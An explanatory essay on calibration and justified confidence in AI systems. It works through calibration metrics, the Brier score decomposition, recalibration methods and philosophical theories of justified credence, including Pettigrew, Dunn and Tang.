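# Justified Confidence in AI Systems: Calibration, Reliability and Accessible Reasons

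## What confidence, calibration and justification are

Many AI systems attach confidence levels to their outputs. For example, a weather model might give a 90% chance of sun, or a language model might answer a medical question with 80% confidence. Statisticians check such numbers by counting how often the claims turn out to be true. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, also ask whether the confidence is justified, which means roughly that it rests on a good enough basis.

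Richard Pettigrew's *What is justified credence?* (2018) describes two people, Aafira and Halim, who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has seen today's weather and remembers that about nine in ten days that followed similar weather were sunny. Halim is confident only because he likes the sun. If tomorrow is sunny, they will have been equally right, yet only Aafira's confidence seems justified. Someone who saw only the two numbers could not tell whose confidence was justified, and a person reading "90%" in a language model's output is in much the same position.

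### Where a model's confidence can be found

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and measure it from 0 to 1. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a credence of 0.25 in rain today, which means the believer gives rain a one in four chance.

It is less obvious what a language model's credence would be. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

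Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways to get a confidence level from a language model, using the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and accept the figure in its reply, such as "75%". She can ask a hundred times who directed the film and use the share of replies that name Fincher. If 95 do, the confidence is about 0.95, and if only 40 do, with the rest split between Tarantino and Coppola, it is about 0.4. Or she can ask whether the claim is true or false and read off the probability of the token "True". A fourth way uses the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute between input and output. Researchers train a separate model, called a probe, to tell from these numbers alone whether the sentence being processed is true. Herrmann and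 Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to reading a person's belief off a brain scan.

The number or phrase in the reply is the model's stated confidence. Token probabilities, activations and agreement between samples provide only estimates of its internal confidence. The share of replies that name Fincher depends partly on the temperature, a setting the user chooses that sharpens or flattens the distribution over tokens before the draw. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice. Token probabilities are also hard to convert into credences, because they attach to words rather than claims. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm that Fincher directed the film, so perhaps their probabilities should be added together. But there is no obvious rule for combining 70% on "Yes" with 12%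 on "probably", and rewording the question can change all the figures.

Many current models also write text called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. For a sum, the trace may contain the intermediate steps; for a diagnosis, it may list the symptoms that count for and against it. The model then computes its answer, and any stated confidence, from both the question and the trace. A trace reads like a list of reasons, but those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

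### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives confidence x, a fraction x are true. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer, and it differs from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

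Three measures are in common use. To see how they work, suppose a model answers twenty quiz questions at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.40 |
| All | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | ECE = 0.10 | 4.30 (Brier score = 0.215) |

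Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the ECE is (10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.2) / 20, or 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A lower score is better. A right answer at confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The total for the twenty answers is 4.30, so the Brier score is 0.215.

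AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting half. Thirteen right and seven wrong answers make 91 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 49 of them and the same confidence in 28, so the AUROC is (49 + 14) / 91, or about 0.69. Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

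If the model had given all twenty answers a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would fall to zero, because 65% of the answers are right, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5 and its Brier score would worsen to 0.2275. This flat forecast lacks resolution, the degree to which different levels of confidence separate true claims from false ones, and ECE does not measure that. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so it does not measure calibration. Adding 0.1 to every confidence in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.69 but raise the ECE to 0.15.

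The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that people minimise their expected penalty by reporting their real credence. Someone whose credence is p and who reports r expects a penalty of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when r = p, and the second does not depend on r. Economists use this property to elicit people's real credences by paying them according to their score. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this method does not carry over to language models, which cannot receive the money and may not be motivated by it.

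These measures are easy to apply, at least where answers are plainly right or wrong, but few developers report them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. The measures also don't depend on where the confidence came from, since their only inputs are the confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right.

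### Justification

Aafira and Halim differ in where their confidence comes from, and epistemologists use two terms to describe this difference. Propositional justification is having good enough reasons for a belief, whether or not one holds the belief. Doxastic justification is holding the belief because of those reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* illustrates propositional justification with Alice, whose evidence supports the view that housing prices will rise, although she has not yet drawn any conclusion from it. If Halim remembers the same run of sunny days as Aafira but ignores it, he has propositional justification for his 90% confidence but not doxastic justification.

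The basing relation links a belief to the reasons for which someone actually holds it. Pettigrew borrows a related notion, the ground of a belief, from the philosopher William Alston. A belief's ground consists of the features of the input that the believer actually takes into account in forming it. In one of Pettigrew's cases, an urn holds 100 numbered balls, half of them white. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but considers only the number and gives credence 0.5 to its being white. Pettigrew counts this credence as doxastically justified, because it fits its ground, but not propositionally justified, because the person's full evidence supports a credence near 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia's stricter definition requires both good reasons and the right basis, and the 0.5 credence meets neither requirement.

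What makes a reason or a basis good enough is the subject of a long dispute.

Internalism is the view that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer, so two thinkers who are internally alike are justified in the same beliefs. According to access internalism, justification depends only on reasons the believer can reach by reflection.

Reliabilism is the view that a belief's justification depends on how well the process or ground behind the belief tracks the truth. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. A credence tracks the truth, roughly, when it matches how often such claims are true.

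Both views favour Aafira because she can cite the past weather, which is in fact a good guide. They disagree when a believer has a good record or good reasons, but not both. They also don't always concern the same kind of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* notes that many internalists concentrate on propositional justification, while Alvin Goldman's founding theory of reliabilism concerns doxastic justification.

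The same ambiguity appears in research on language models. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the standard philosophical definitions of knowledge and asked what each would require of a model. If knowledge is justified true belief, they suggest that the justification could be, among other things, a derivation in a chain of thought or the probability a calibrated model assigns to the statement. An internalist might accept the derivation, while a reliabilist might accept the probability. Fierro and colleagues consider it an open question which candidates are valid.

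### Whether models have credences at all

A language model's confidence can be justified only if the model has confidence, and philosophers disagree about whether any do. On what Keeling and Street call the mentalist reading, credences, or degrees of confidence, are real mental states that combine with an agent's preferences to cause behaviour. On the behaviourist reading, they are a formal device that a theorist derives from the agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it in the mentalist sense, and that it is plausible but unproven that models have such states. For example, a model that navigates a simulated space by text commands and then describes the layout may be tracking how likely various layouts are, or it may be exploiting statistical patterns in language. Probes can tell true sentences from false ones better than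 chance, so a model's activations carry information about truth, but that information may not take the form of a claim paired with a degree of confidence.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that developers train language models from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs the models had would be about correlations between tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein think such arguments confuse a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in many domains because doing so helped them reproduce. This seems right, but it shows only that models could have beliefs. To find evidence that they do, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests of a belief-like internal state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and whether the model uses the state to produce its output.

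*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites findings that the credences models report are incoherent, meaning that they break basic axioms of probability. These findings are hard to interpret because, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) observes, either the underlying beliefs are incoherent or the measurement method doesn't capture them accurately.

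We can leave much of this open by asking what a state does instead of what it is. Chalmers writes that a thermostat arguably has no beliefs, but plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He proposes to study such "generalized propositional attitudes" in AI systems without first deciding whether the systems have minds. His later *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* discusses quasi-beliefs in the same spirit.

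Put in these functional terms, the question is open to experiment. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had models give the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, make a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability is the one the model acts on, then the decision should reveal nothing further about the patient's true condition. In fact it did reveal a little more, though for the strongest models the discrepancy was small. (This is a different test from calibration, since a decision-maker can act consistently on a badly calibrated belief.)

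Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one hidden number per case could account for a model's responses to 16 prompts. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease or accept a bet at given odds. They required the chance of each decision to rise steadily with the hidden number, as it would if the number were a degree of belief. For highly capable models, the number inferred from one set of responses ranked the held-out responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other responses.

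In a side experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled several reasoning traces for the same case, then asked the model for a probability several times after each one. Differences between traces accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities. So the confidence belongs partly to the model, as fixed by its training, and partly to the particular run.

Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that models believe anything. But a functional sense of belief is probably enough for questions of justification. If a state or report plays the role of a degree of belief, one can ask how well it matches the facts and what supports it.

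### The system's justification and the user's

Whether a system's confidence is justified is a separate question from whether a person is justified in relying on it, because the person has different evidence, which may be better or worse than the system's. A doctor who has checked a diagnostic model's record on patients like hers may be justified in acting on its "90%" even if the model arrives at its numbers much as Halim arrives at his. A patient who sees the same "90%" without knowing the model's record or reasons may not be justified in relying on it, even if the number is based on evidence as good as Aafira's.

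## Why a calibrated confidence can still be unjustified

A system can be perfectly calibrated without any information about the claims it is judging. Suppose it takes every claim together with its negation ("Fincher directed *Fight Club*", "Fincher did not direct *Fight Club*") and gives each a confidence of 0.5. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so exactly half of the claims at 0.5 are true, whatever the facts are. Similarly, on a multiple-choice test with four options and one correct answer per question, a system that gives every option 0.25 is perfectly calibrated even if it can't read the language the test is written in.

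If a set of claims doesn't include their negations, a system can be calibrated by knowing only what share of the claims are true and using that share as its confidence in each one. Alvin Goldman saw this as a problem for the idea that reliable credences are calibrated ones. Dunn replies in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* that we should also count the claims a person would have judged in slightly different circumstances, so that a lucky match doesn't make her reliable. This seems right about luck, but a system that assigns 0.5 to every claim and its negation doesn't need luck, because half of those claims are true in all circumstances.

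### Sorting and labelling

In the early 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error and resolution are both averages over claims grouped by confidence, with each group weighted by its size. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its share of true claims. ECE averages the same gaps without squaring them. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's share of true claims and s, the share in the whole set. Uncertainty is s(1 − s), so it depends on the claims and not on the forecaster. For the twenty quiz answers in the previous section, calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.015 − 0.0275 + 0.2275, which gives the Brier score of 0.215.

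Suppose three systems assign confidence to the same 1,000 claims, half of which are true. System A gives every claim 0.5. System B gives 0.9 to 500 claims, of which 450 are true, and 0.1 to the rest, of which 50 are true. System C sorts the claims into the same two groups as B but gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
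| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.1125 |

B's resolution is 0.16 because the share in each of its groups differs from the overall share by 0.4. A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence helps distinguish true claims from false ones. C is worse calibrated than A but has a much better Brier score.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) separates forecasting into two tasks, sorting cases into bins and labelling each bin with a number. Calibration concerns only the labels. The sorting reflects knowledge of the subject, and Foster and Hart measure it with a refinement score equal to uncertainty minus resolution (0.25 for A, 0.09 for B and C). No relabelling will turn A into B, but anyone who knows how C's two groups turned out can relabel them to get B.

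### Calibration on any sequence

System A relies on half the claims being true. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast needs no such assumption. Using only the past weather and its own past forecasts, a procedure for forecasting rain can come as close to calibration as one likes, given enough days, on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

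The procedure has to randomise. Without randomisation, an opponent who controls the weather and knows how the forecaster works could compute tomorrow's forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Rain would then follow all of the low forecasts and none of the high ones. But if the forecaster chooses randomly between, say, 40% and 60%, the opponent must fix the weather without knowing which forecast will be chosen.

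Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that randomising is enough for calibration. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, which may involve chance. Each day she works out the probability of rain and announces it to the nearest 10%. When she announces 70%, the probability is between 65% and 75%. Over many such days, chance should move the observed frequency by no more than another five points, so her forecasts are within ten points of the frequencies.

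The forecaster doesn't know her opponent's strategy, so Hart uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to two-player games with finitely many moves in which both players may randomise. By this theorem, if a player has a good enough reply to each of her opponent's strategies, she also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them. Rounding the forecasts and fixing the number of days makes the forecasting game finite, so such a strategy exists. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, so an error of 0.1 takes a thousand days and an error of 0.01 takes a million. This proof doesn't construct the strategy, but others have constructed several. Hart says journals repeatedly rejected the original paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

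In a later survey, *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) conclude that a calibration test cannot separate a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge from one who knows the true probabilities. Adding more calibration requirements does not solve this problem. Suppose two dry days and two wet days alternate forever. A forecast of 50% every day is calibrated overall, and on the odd and even days taken separately, but it misses the pattern. A tester could require calibration after every run of two dry days, and after many other patterns, but the survey reports that a forecaster can meet any countable list of such requirements on any sequence. It also reports a more general theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, which covers any test that ends after a fixed number of days and that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would very probably pass. An ignorant forecaster can pass such a test with the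 same probability.

A forecaster who starts with no knowledge of the weather but is calibrated after every run of two dry days has in effect learned that rain follows them. The more patterns a test covers, the less her initial ignorance matters. Lance Fortnow and Vohra also found a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring numbers efficiently, which most computer scientists consider computationally infeasible.

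The theorem also assumes feedback after every forecast. A language model that answers users' questions usually doesn't find out which of its answers were right, so it is unlikely to have become calibrated in this way. The theorem still shows that good calibration alone isn't evidence that the forecaster knows anything about the subject.

### Recalibration after the fact

Developers often calibrate a model after training it. In temperature scaling, they take questions with known answers and choose one number to divide the model's raw scores by, so that the resulting probabilities fit the outcomes as well as possible. Platt scaling fits two numbers, one that stretches the scores and one that shifts them. The simplest method is a lookup table. If 70% of the claims to which the model assigned 0.95 turned out to be true, the program prints 0.70 instead.

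Foster and Hart show that a table of this kind lowers the Brier score by exactly the calibration error and leaves the sorting unchanged. They also prove that a running version works on any sequence of weather. Each day, it replaces the forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's calibration error. The person making the replacement needs the forecaster's record but no knowledge of the weather.

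The mapping does not seem to make the system's own confidence justified. Suppose a friend of Halim's has noticed that when he is 90% confident of sun, the sun comes out 60% of the time. When she hears him say "90%", she becomes 60% confident. Her confidence seems justified because it rests on a record she has examined. Halim's is no better justified than before, since he still expects sun because he likes it. Nobody has told him about his record. If he learned of it and corrected himself, he would gain a reason he could cite.

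A network under temperature scaling is in Halim's position, and the developer is in the friend's. The network responds to the same features of the input and computes the same raw scores as before. But if we count the network and the mapping together as the system, the number the user sees comes from a process with a good record. A reliabilist shouldn't object that a developer fitted the last step, because developers fitted all the other steps too. An internalist will object that the system contains only the fitted temperature and not the outcomes that support it. So the mapping justifies the developer's confidence, and on a reliabilist view perhaps the combined system's, but it gives the network no new reasons. In either case, the support extends only to questions like those the developer used to fit the mapping.

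A model's confidence can sometimes be corrected without checking any answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects a strong, overconfident model by comparing it with a weaker model assumed to be calibrated. In the paper's example, the strong model gives half of a set of investments a 10% chance of doubling in value and the other half a 70% chance, which implies that 40% will double overall. The weaker model gives every investment a 50% chance, so it has no resolution, but it can still be used to correct a model that does. If the weaker model is calibrated, the strong model's figures must be too low on average, and the smallest correction, measured by squared distance, raises them to 20% and 80%. In tests on three families of small language models, the method cut ECE by more than 40% on common benchmarks. However, the corrected 80% is only as well supported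 as the assumption that the weaker model is calibrated, and the correction uses no new evidence about any individual investment.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports how Platt scaling affects a confidence score computed from token probabilities. On PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, it reduced the score's ECE from 0.39 to 0.28, averaged over eleven language models. AUROC, which depends only on how the score ranks the answers, stayed at 0.84. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Platt scaling raised ECE from 0.08 to 0.10.

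### Confidence that ignores the answer

Xia and colleagues mainly asked whether a confidence level responds to the right things. They compared ten methods of extracting confidence, including token probabilities, stated confidence and probes, on four sets of questions. The models ranged up to GPT-4o and are no longer current, but the tests would work on any model.

To measure robustness, the researchers kept the question fixed and reworded the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They measured the standard deviation of the confidence across the wordings that led to equivalent answers, then subtracted the average from 1. A score of 1 means that rewording did not change the confidence in those answers.

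To measure sensitivity, they sampled ten answers to each question and had GPT-4o group them by meaning. They then compared the difference in confidence between the most common and rarest answers with the difference among rewordings of the most common answer. A score near 0 means that confidence hardly depends on which answer the model gave.

Here are the PopQA results for four of the methods, averaged over the models. Attention Score and Hidden Score are computed from the model's internal states. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a probe that reads the activations at the end of the question, and SAPLMA is a probe that reads them at the end of the answer.

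| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Hidden Score | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Attention Score and Hidden Score have the lowest ECE of all ten methods on these questions, but they separate right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, which makes them close to real examples of System A.

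P(IK) is a more interesting case because its AUROC is good. It has learned which questions the model tends to get right, but it is computed before the model writes an answer, so it can't take the answer into account. If the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia on one run and Canberra on another, P(IK) gives both answers the same confidence. If that confidence is 0.8, two incompatible claims each have a probability of 0.8, which is incoherent. A student may reasonably expect to get four out of five easy questions right, so difficulty is a real ground for confidence, but it is a poor ground for believing Sydney over Canberra.

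Xia and colleagues confirmed with a simulation that the usual measures can fail to detect when confidence doesn't depend on the answer. They built an artificial estimator that based its confidence only on how hard each question was. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, but its sensitivity was zero.

High sensitivity doesn't prove that a confidence has good grounds either. The measure ignores which answer is correct, so a method that was always more confident in the wrong answer could score well. It also depends on how far apart the confidence scores are. Platt scaling cut the sensitivity of the token-probability score on PopQA from 0.20 to 0.04, but part of that drop may reflect scores that lie closer together. Low sensitivity is stronger evidence of poor grounds, because a confidence that doesn't change with the answer can't rest on reasons for that answer.

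### Whether accuracy is enough

One might accept all this and still deny that a system needs reasons, because systems like A fail for lack of resolution, which a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score already penalises. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by their Brier scores and not by calibration alone. A forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather turns out to be, but she can't guarantee a low Brier score, because that requires finding patterns in the weather.

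The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that calibration is also a bad target, because over a short run it rewards hedging. Suppose a forecaster judges twenty independent claims, and her real credence is 0.9 in ten of them and 0.1 in the others. If she reports these numbers, she should expect a calibration error of 0.009, because chance will produce some gap between her forecasts and the frequencies. If she reports 0.5 for all twenty, she should expect an error of only 0.0045, since chance variation averages out better in one large group than in two small ones. She therefore improves her expected calibration by hiding which claims she thinks are likely to be true. Under the Brier score, she gets the best expected score by reporting her real credences.

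This is a strong reply, and probably the right one for comparing systems. It is less helpful for judging whether a single confidence is justified.

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for honestly reporting their credence, whatever its source, so Halim and Aafira both expect to score best by reporting 90%. Expected calibration doesn't distinguish them either. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that forecasters who have coherent probabilities and update them in the standard way each expect to be well calibrated, even if they disagree about almost everything.

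Actual scores do better than expected ones, because Halim's habit will worsen his score over many days. But a long-run score measures the habit, not today's forecast. If the sun comes out tomorrow, Halim and Aafira each receive a penalty of 0.01. Likewise, if System B reached 999 of its confidences by weighing evidence and one by something like wishful thinking, its Brier score would be the same as if it had reached the same numbers by weighing evidence every time. Errors can also cancel between groups of claims, so a good average doesn't guarantee good confidence in each group.

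It is also unclear what score would be good enough. Nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin, but the same score is poor where rain falls exactly every other day. Foster and Vohra point out in their survey that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate a single forecaster when the source of outcomes is unknown. Judging how low the score should be requires already knowing how predictable the outcomes are.

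Dunn gives an example in which the better score goes with the worse justification. One process detects a blue patch in a tree and assigns a confidence of 0.95 that there is a blue jay, and 95% of such patches are blue jays. Another detects a red patch and assigns a confidence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal, and 70% of such patches are cardinals, because some are berries. A faulty version of the blue jay process detects the same blue patches but assigns only 0.6. The expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0475 for the blue jay process, 0.21 for the cardinal process and 0.17 for the faulty process. So the faulty process scores better than the cardinal process, even though 0.7 is exactly the right confidence for a red patch and 0.6 is far too low for a blue one.

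A defender of the Brier score could adjust for the difficulty of the cases by subtracting the best score available to anyone who sees only the patch. The blue jay and cardinal processes then score 0 and the faulty one scores 0.1225, which is the order Dunn wants. But 0.1225 is (0.95 − 0.6)², the faulty process's calibration error, so the adjusted score is again a measure of calibration, taken separately for each feature that a process responds to.

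This is close to the condition in *What is justified credence?*, where a credence is doxastically justified if it roughly equals the probability that the claim is true given the credence's ground. Pettigrew also asks why this match is worth having, which he calls the connection problem. To apply the condition to a language model's "90%", we would need to know which features of the input it was based on, and we can't work that out from the number or its score.

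## Justification as the reliability of the process

Pettigrew's condition for justified credence grew out of Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory of all-or-nothing belief, in which a reliable process is one that yields mostly true beliefs. Reliable processes include good eyesight, memory and careful reasoning, but not wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague because the everyday notion of justification is vague too, but the share has to be well above half.

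The theory makes justification depend on what caused a belief, so good evidence that played no part in producing the belief doesn't help justify it. Beliefs that come from inference need a second principle, since even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman required the premises to be justified and the reasoning to be conditionally reliable, meaning that it yields mostly true conclusions from true premises. The chain of justification ends with processes like perception, which don't take other beliefs as input.

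### Why credences need a different measure

A credence of 0.5 that the streets are wet is neither true nor false, so we can't measure the reliability of a process that produces credences by the share of its outputs that are true. Tang considers several solutions in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*. The simplest is to count how often the claims themselves are true, but a process can score perfectly on this measure while producing credences that are plainly too low. Suppose someone knows that it rains on 90% of days in her city but gives rain a credence of 0.51 every day. If it rains every day next month, all of her credences will be in true claims.

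Another repair requires credences to match objective chances. In Tang's counterexample, Jack's assertions are known to be true 60% of the time. He makes a series of assertions about matters that are already settled, so the chance that each one is true is either 1 or 0. A credence of 0.6 in each assertion seems right, but it doesn't match any of the chances.

The average Brier score doesn't work either, because it penalizes processes that rightly produce middling credences, as Dunn's bird example showed. In Tang's example, someone glimpses the silhouette of a horse and is rightly only fairly confident that a horse is there.

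### Counting actual and nearby cases

Dunn thinks calibration is the right measure of reliability if we count nearby cases as well as actual ones. A process's truth-ratio for credence x is the share of the claims it gives credence x in these cases that are true. The process is perfectly reliable if its truth-ratio equals x for every credence x it gives, and it becomes less reliable as its calibration error grows.

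To show how considering nearby cases excludes luck, Dunn imagines a professor who lies to every odd-numbered student who visits him each day and tells the truth to the rest. Jane believes whatever he tells her, and by chance she has always been an even-numbered visitor. Her record is perfect, but she could easily have arrived one place earlier and been lied to. To judge her process, we vary accidents such as her place in the queue and hold fixed the professor's habit and her way of forming beliefs. Dunn admits that it is hard to say in general how far the circumstances should vary.

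The measure leaves out resolution, as a second example shows. Of 100 patients with a swollen finger, 70 have a broken one. One process uses only the swelling and gives every patient a 0.7 chance of a break. Another also uses the level of pain. It gives 0.9 to the 50 patients in severe pain, of whom 45 have a break, and 0.5 to the 50 in mild pain, of whom 25 do. If these frequencies are stable, both processes are perfectly reliable, though any doctor would prefer the second. Dunn replies that the second process is more informative but not more reliable. He concedes that a doctor who could use either would be more justified in using the second, because it uses all the evidence the first does and more.

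### Matching the ground

Tang builds evidence into the account from the start. In his first version, a believer S is justified in having credence x in a claim X if the credence rests on a ground g and

P(X | S has g) ≈ x

In words, the probability that X is true, given that S has that ground, is roughly x. This probability is a hypothetical frequency, meaning how often such claims would be true over many cases in which S had such a ground. Actual frequencies are unsuitable because a coin tossed only once ever lands heads either 100% or 0% of the time. Objective chances might also be unsuitable, since they may all be 1 or 0 in a deterministic universe.

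Under the formula, Aafira's confidence is better justified than Halim's, because her 0.9 matches how often similar days have been sunny. If sunny days are no more common when Halim wants sun, and 60% of all days are sunny, his ground supports a confidence of only 0.6.

The case of ball 73 shows why this first version isn't enough. The person's credence of 0.5 that the ball is white matches the ground it rests on, the ball's number. But the person also has a more inclusive ground, the sight of a white ball, which makes the probability nearly 1. Tang's own example is a person who seems to see an elephant and ignores her memory of taking a drug that causes elephant hallucinations. He therefore adds a second clause, which requires that the believer not have a more inclusive ground on which the probability differs from x.

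*What is justified credence?* argues against this repair with an example about a die. Persi rolls a fair die and looks at it. He tells Mia that the number is below 4 and that it is above 1. He tells Noor that it is 2 or 3. Mia and Noor each have a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, and only because the die is fair.

| Ground | Who has it | Probability of an even number |
|---|---|---|
| The die is fair | Both | 1/2 |
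| It is fair and the number is below 4 | Mia | 1/3 |
| It is fair and the number is above 1 | Mia | 3/5 |
| It is fair and the number is 2 or 3 | Both | 1/2 |

Tang's second clause counts Noor's credence as justified and Mia's as unjustified, because Mia has a ground that makes the probability 1/3. Yet they have the same credence for the same reason, and the same total information about the number, so it is hard to see why anyone would approve of only one of the credences.

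Pettigrew concludes that the second clause conflates doxastic justification, which requires a match with the ground a credence actually rests on, with propositional justification, which requires a match with the believer's most inclusive ground. Once the two are separated, the grounds in between no longer matter, so Mia and Noor are both justified in both senses.

This seems better than Tang's repair, although it is lenient towards Mia and Noor, who ignored what Persi told them and were lucky that it made no difference. Both would fail a stricter test that required a credence to be based on the most inclusive ground as well as match it.

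### Why the two accounts agree

Dunn evaluates processes and Tang evaluates single credences, but Pettigrew argues that the same credences are justified on both accounts. To apply Dunn's measure to a single credence, we have to say which process produced it, but that process can be described in many ways, each with a different record (the generality problem). Pettigrew adapts a solution from Juan Comesaña. Every theory of doxastic justification already needs some notion of what a credence is based on, to distinguish people who use their evidence from people who ignore it. We can use that notion to define the process as the one that produces credence x in proposition X on ground g.

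The rest of the argument is short:

1. This process has only one output, credence x in X, so it is calibrated if its truth-ratio for x is x.
2. It operates in exactly those nearby cases in which S has ground g.
3. Its truth-ratio is therefore the share of those cases in which X is true.
4. If probabilities are hypothetical frequencies, that share is roughly P(X | S has g).

So the process is calibrated when P(X | S has g) ≈ x, which is Tang's formula without the second clause.

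The argument works well for a claim like "it will be sunny tomorrow", which is true in some nearby cases and false in others. It works less well for settled facts. Tang describes Ida, who hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and gives this a credence of 0.9. If we count only cases involving this claim, the frequency of truth is 1 or 0, so it can't match her credence. Tang therefore counts other claims that Ida would accept in the same way. If the mechanism in her mind responds to anything her biology teacher says about Darwin, those statements are the relevant cases. Her father's statements don't count, and the pitch of her teacher's voice doesn't matter.

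Pettigrew's definition of the process holds X fixed, so for settled facts the two accounts agree only if we relax the definition to cover similar claims. This matters for language models because many of the questions people ask them are about settled facts.

### Why the match is worth having

A credence could match many quantities, including the share of people with ground g who believe X. Pettigrew's connection problem is to explain why matching P(X | S has g) matters when matching the others doesn't. Calibration can't be valuable for its own sake, because a system can achieve it trivially.

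His solution starts from accuracy. It is better to have a high credence in a true claim and a low credence in a false one. A credence is then justified if, given its ground, no other credence would have noticeably better expected accuracy.

Let p be P(X | S has g). Under any proper scoring rule, a credence of p has the lowest expected penalty. If p is 0.9, for example, the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for a credence of 0.9, 0.10 for certainty and 0.18 for a credence of 0.6. So the same credences meet this condition as met the previous one, but this condition also explains that they are good because they are the most accurate credences possible given the ground.

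In the argument that proper scoring rules give forecasters a reason to report their real credence, p was that credence. Here p is an objective frequency, which makes the account reliabilist. Halim expects to score best with 0.9, but given the actual frequencies he would score better with 0.6.

A similar calculation explains why all-or-nothing beliefs need a high share of truths. Suppose a true belief has value R, a false one has value −W, and suspending judgement has value 0. If X has probability p of being true, believing X is better than suspending judgement when pR > (1 − p)W, or equivalently when p > W/(R + W). If W is four times R, the threshold is 0.8.

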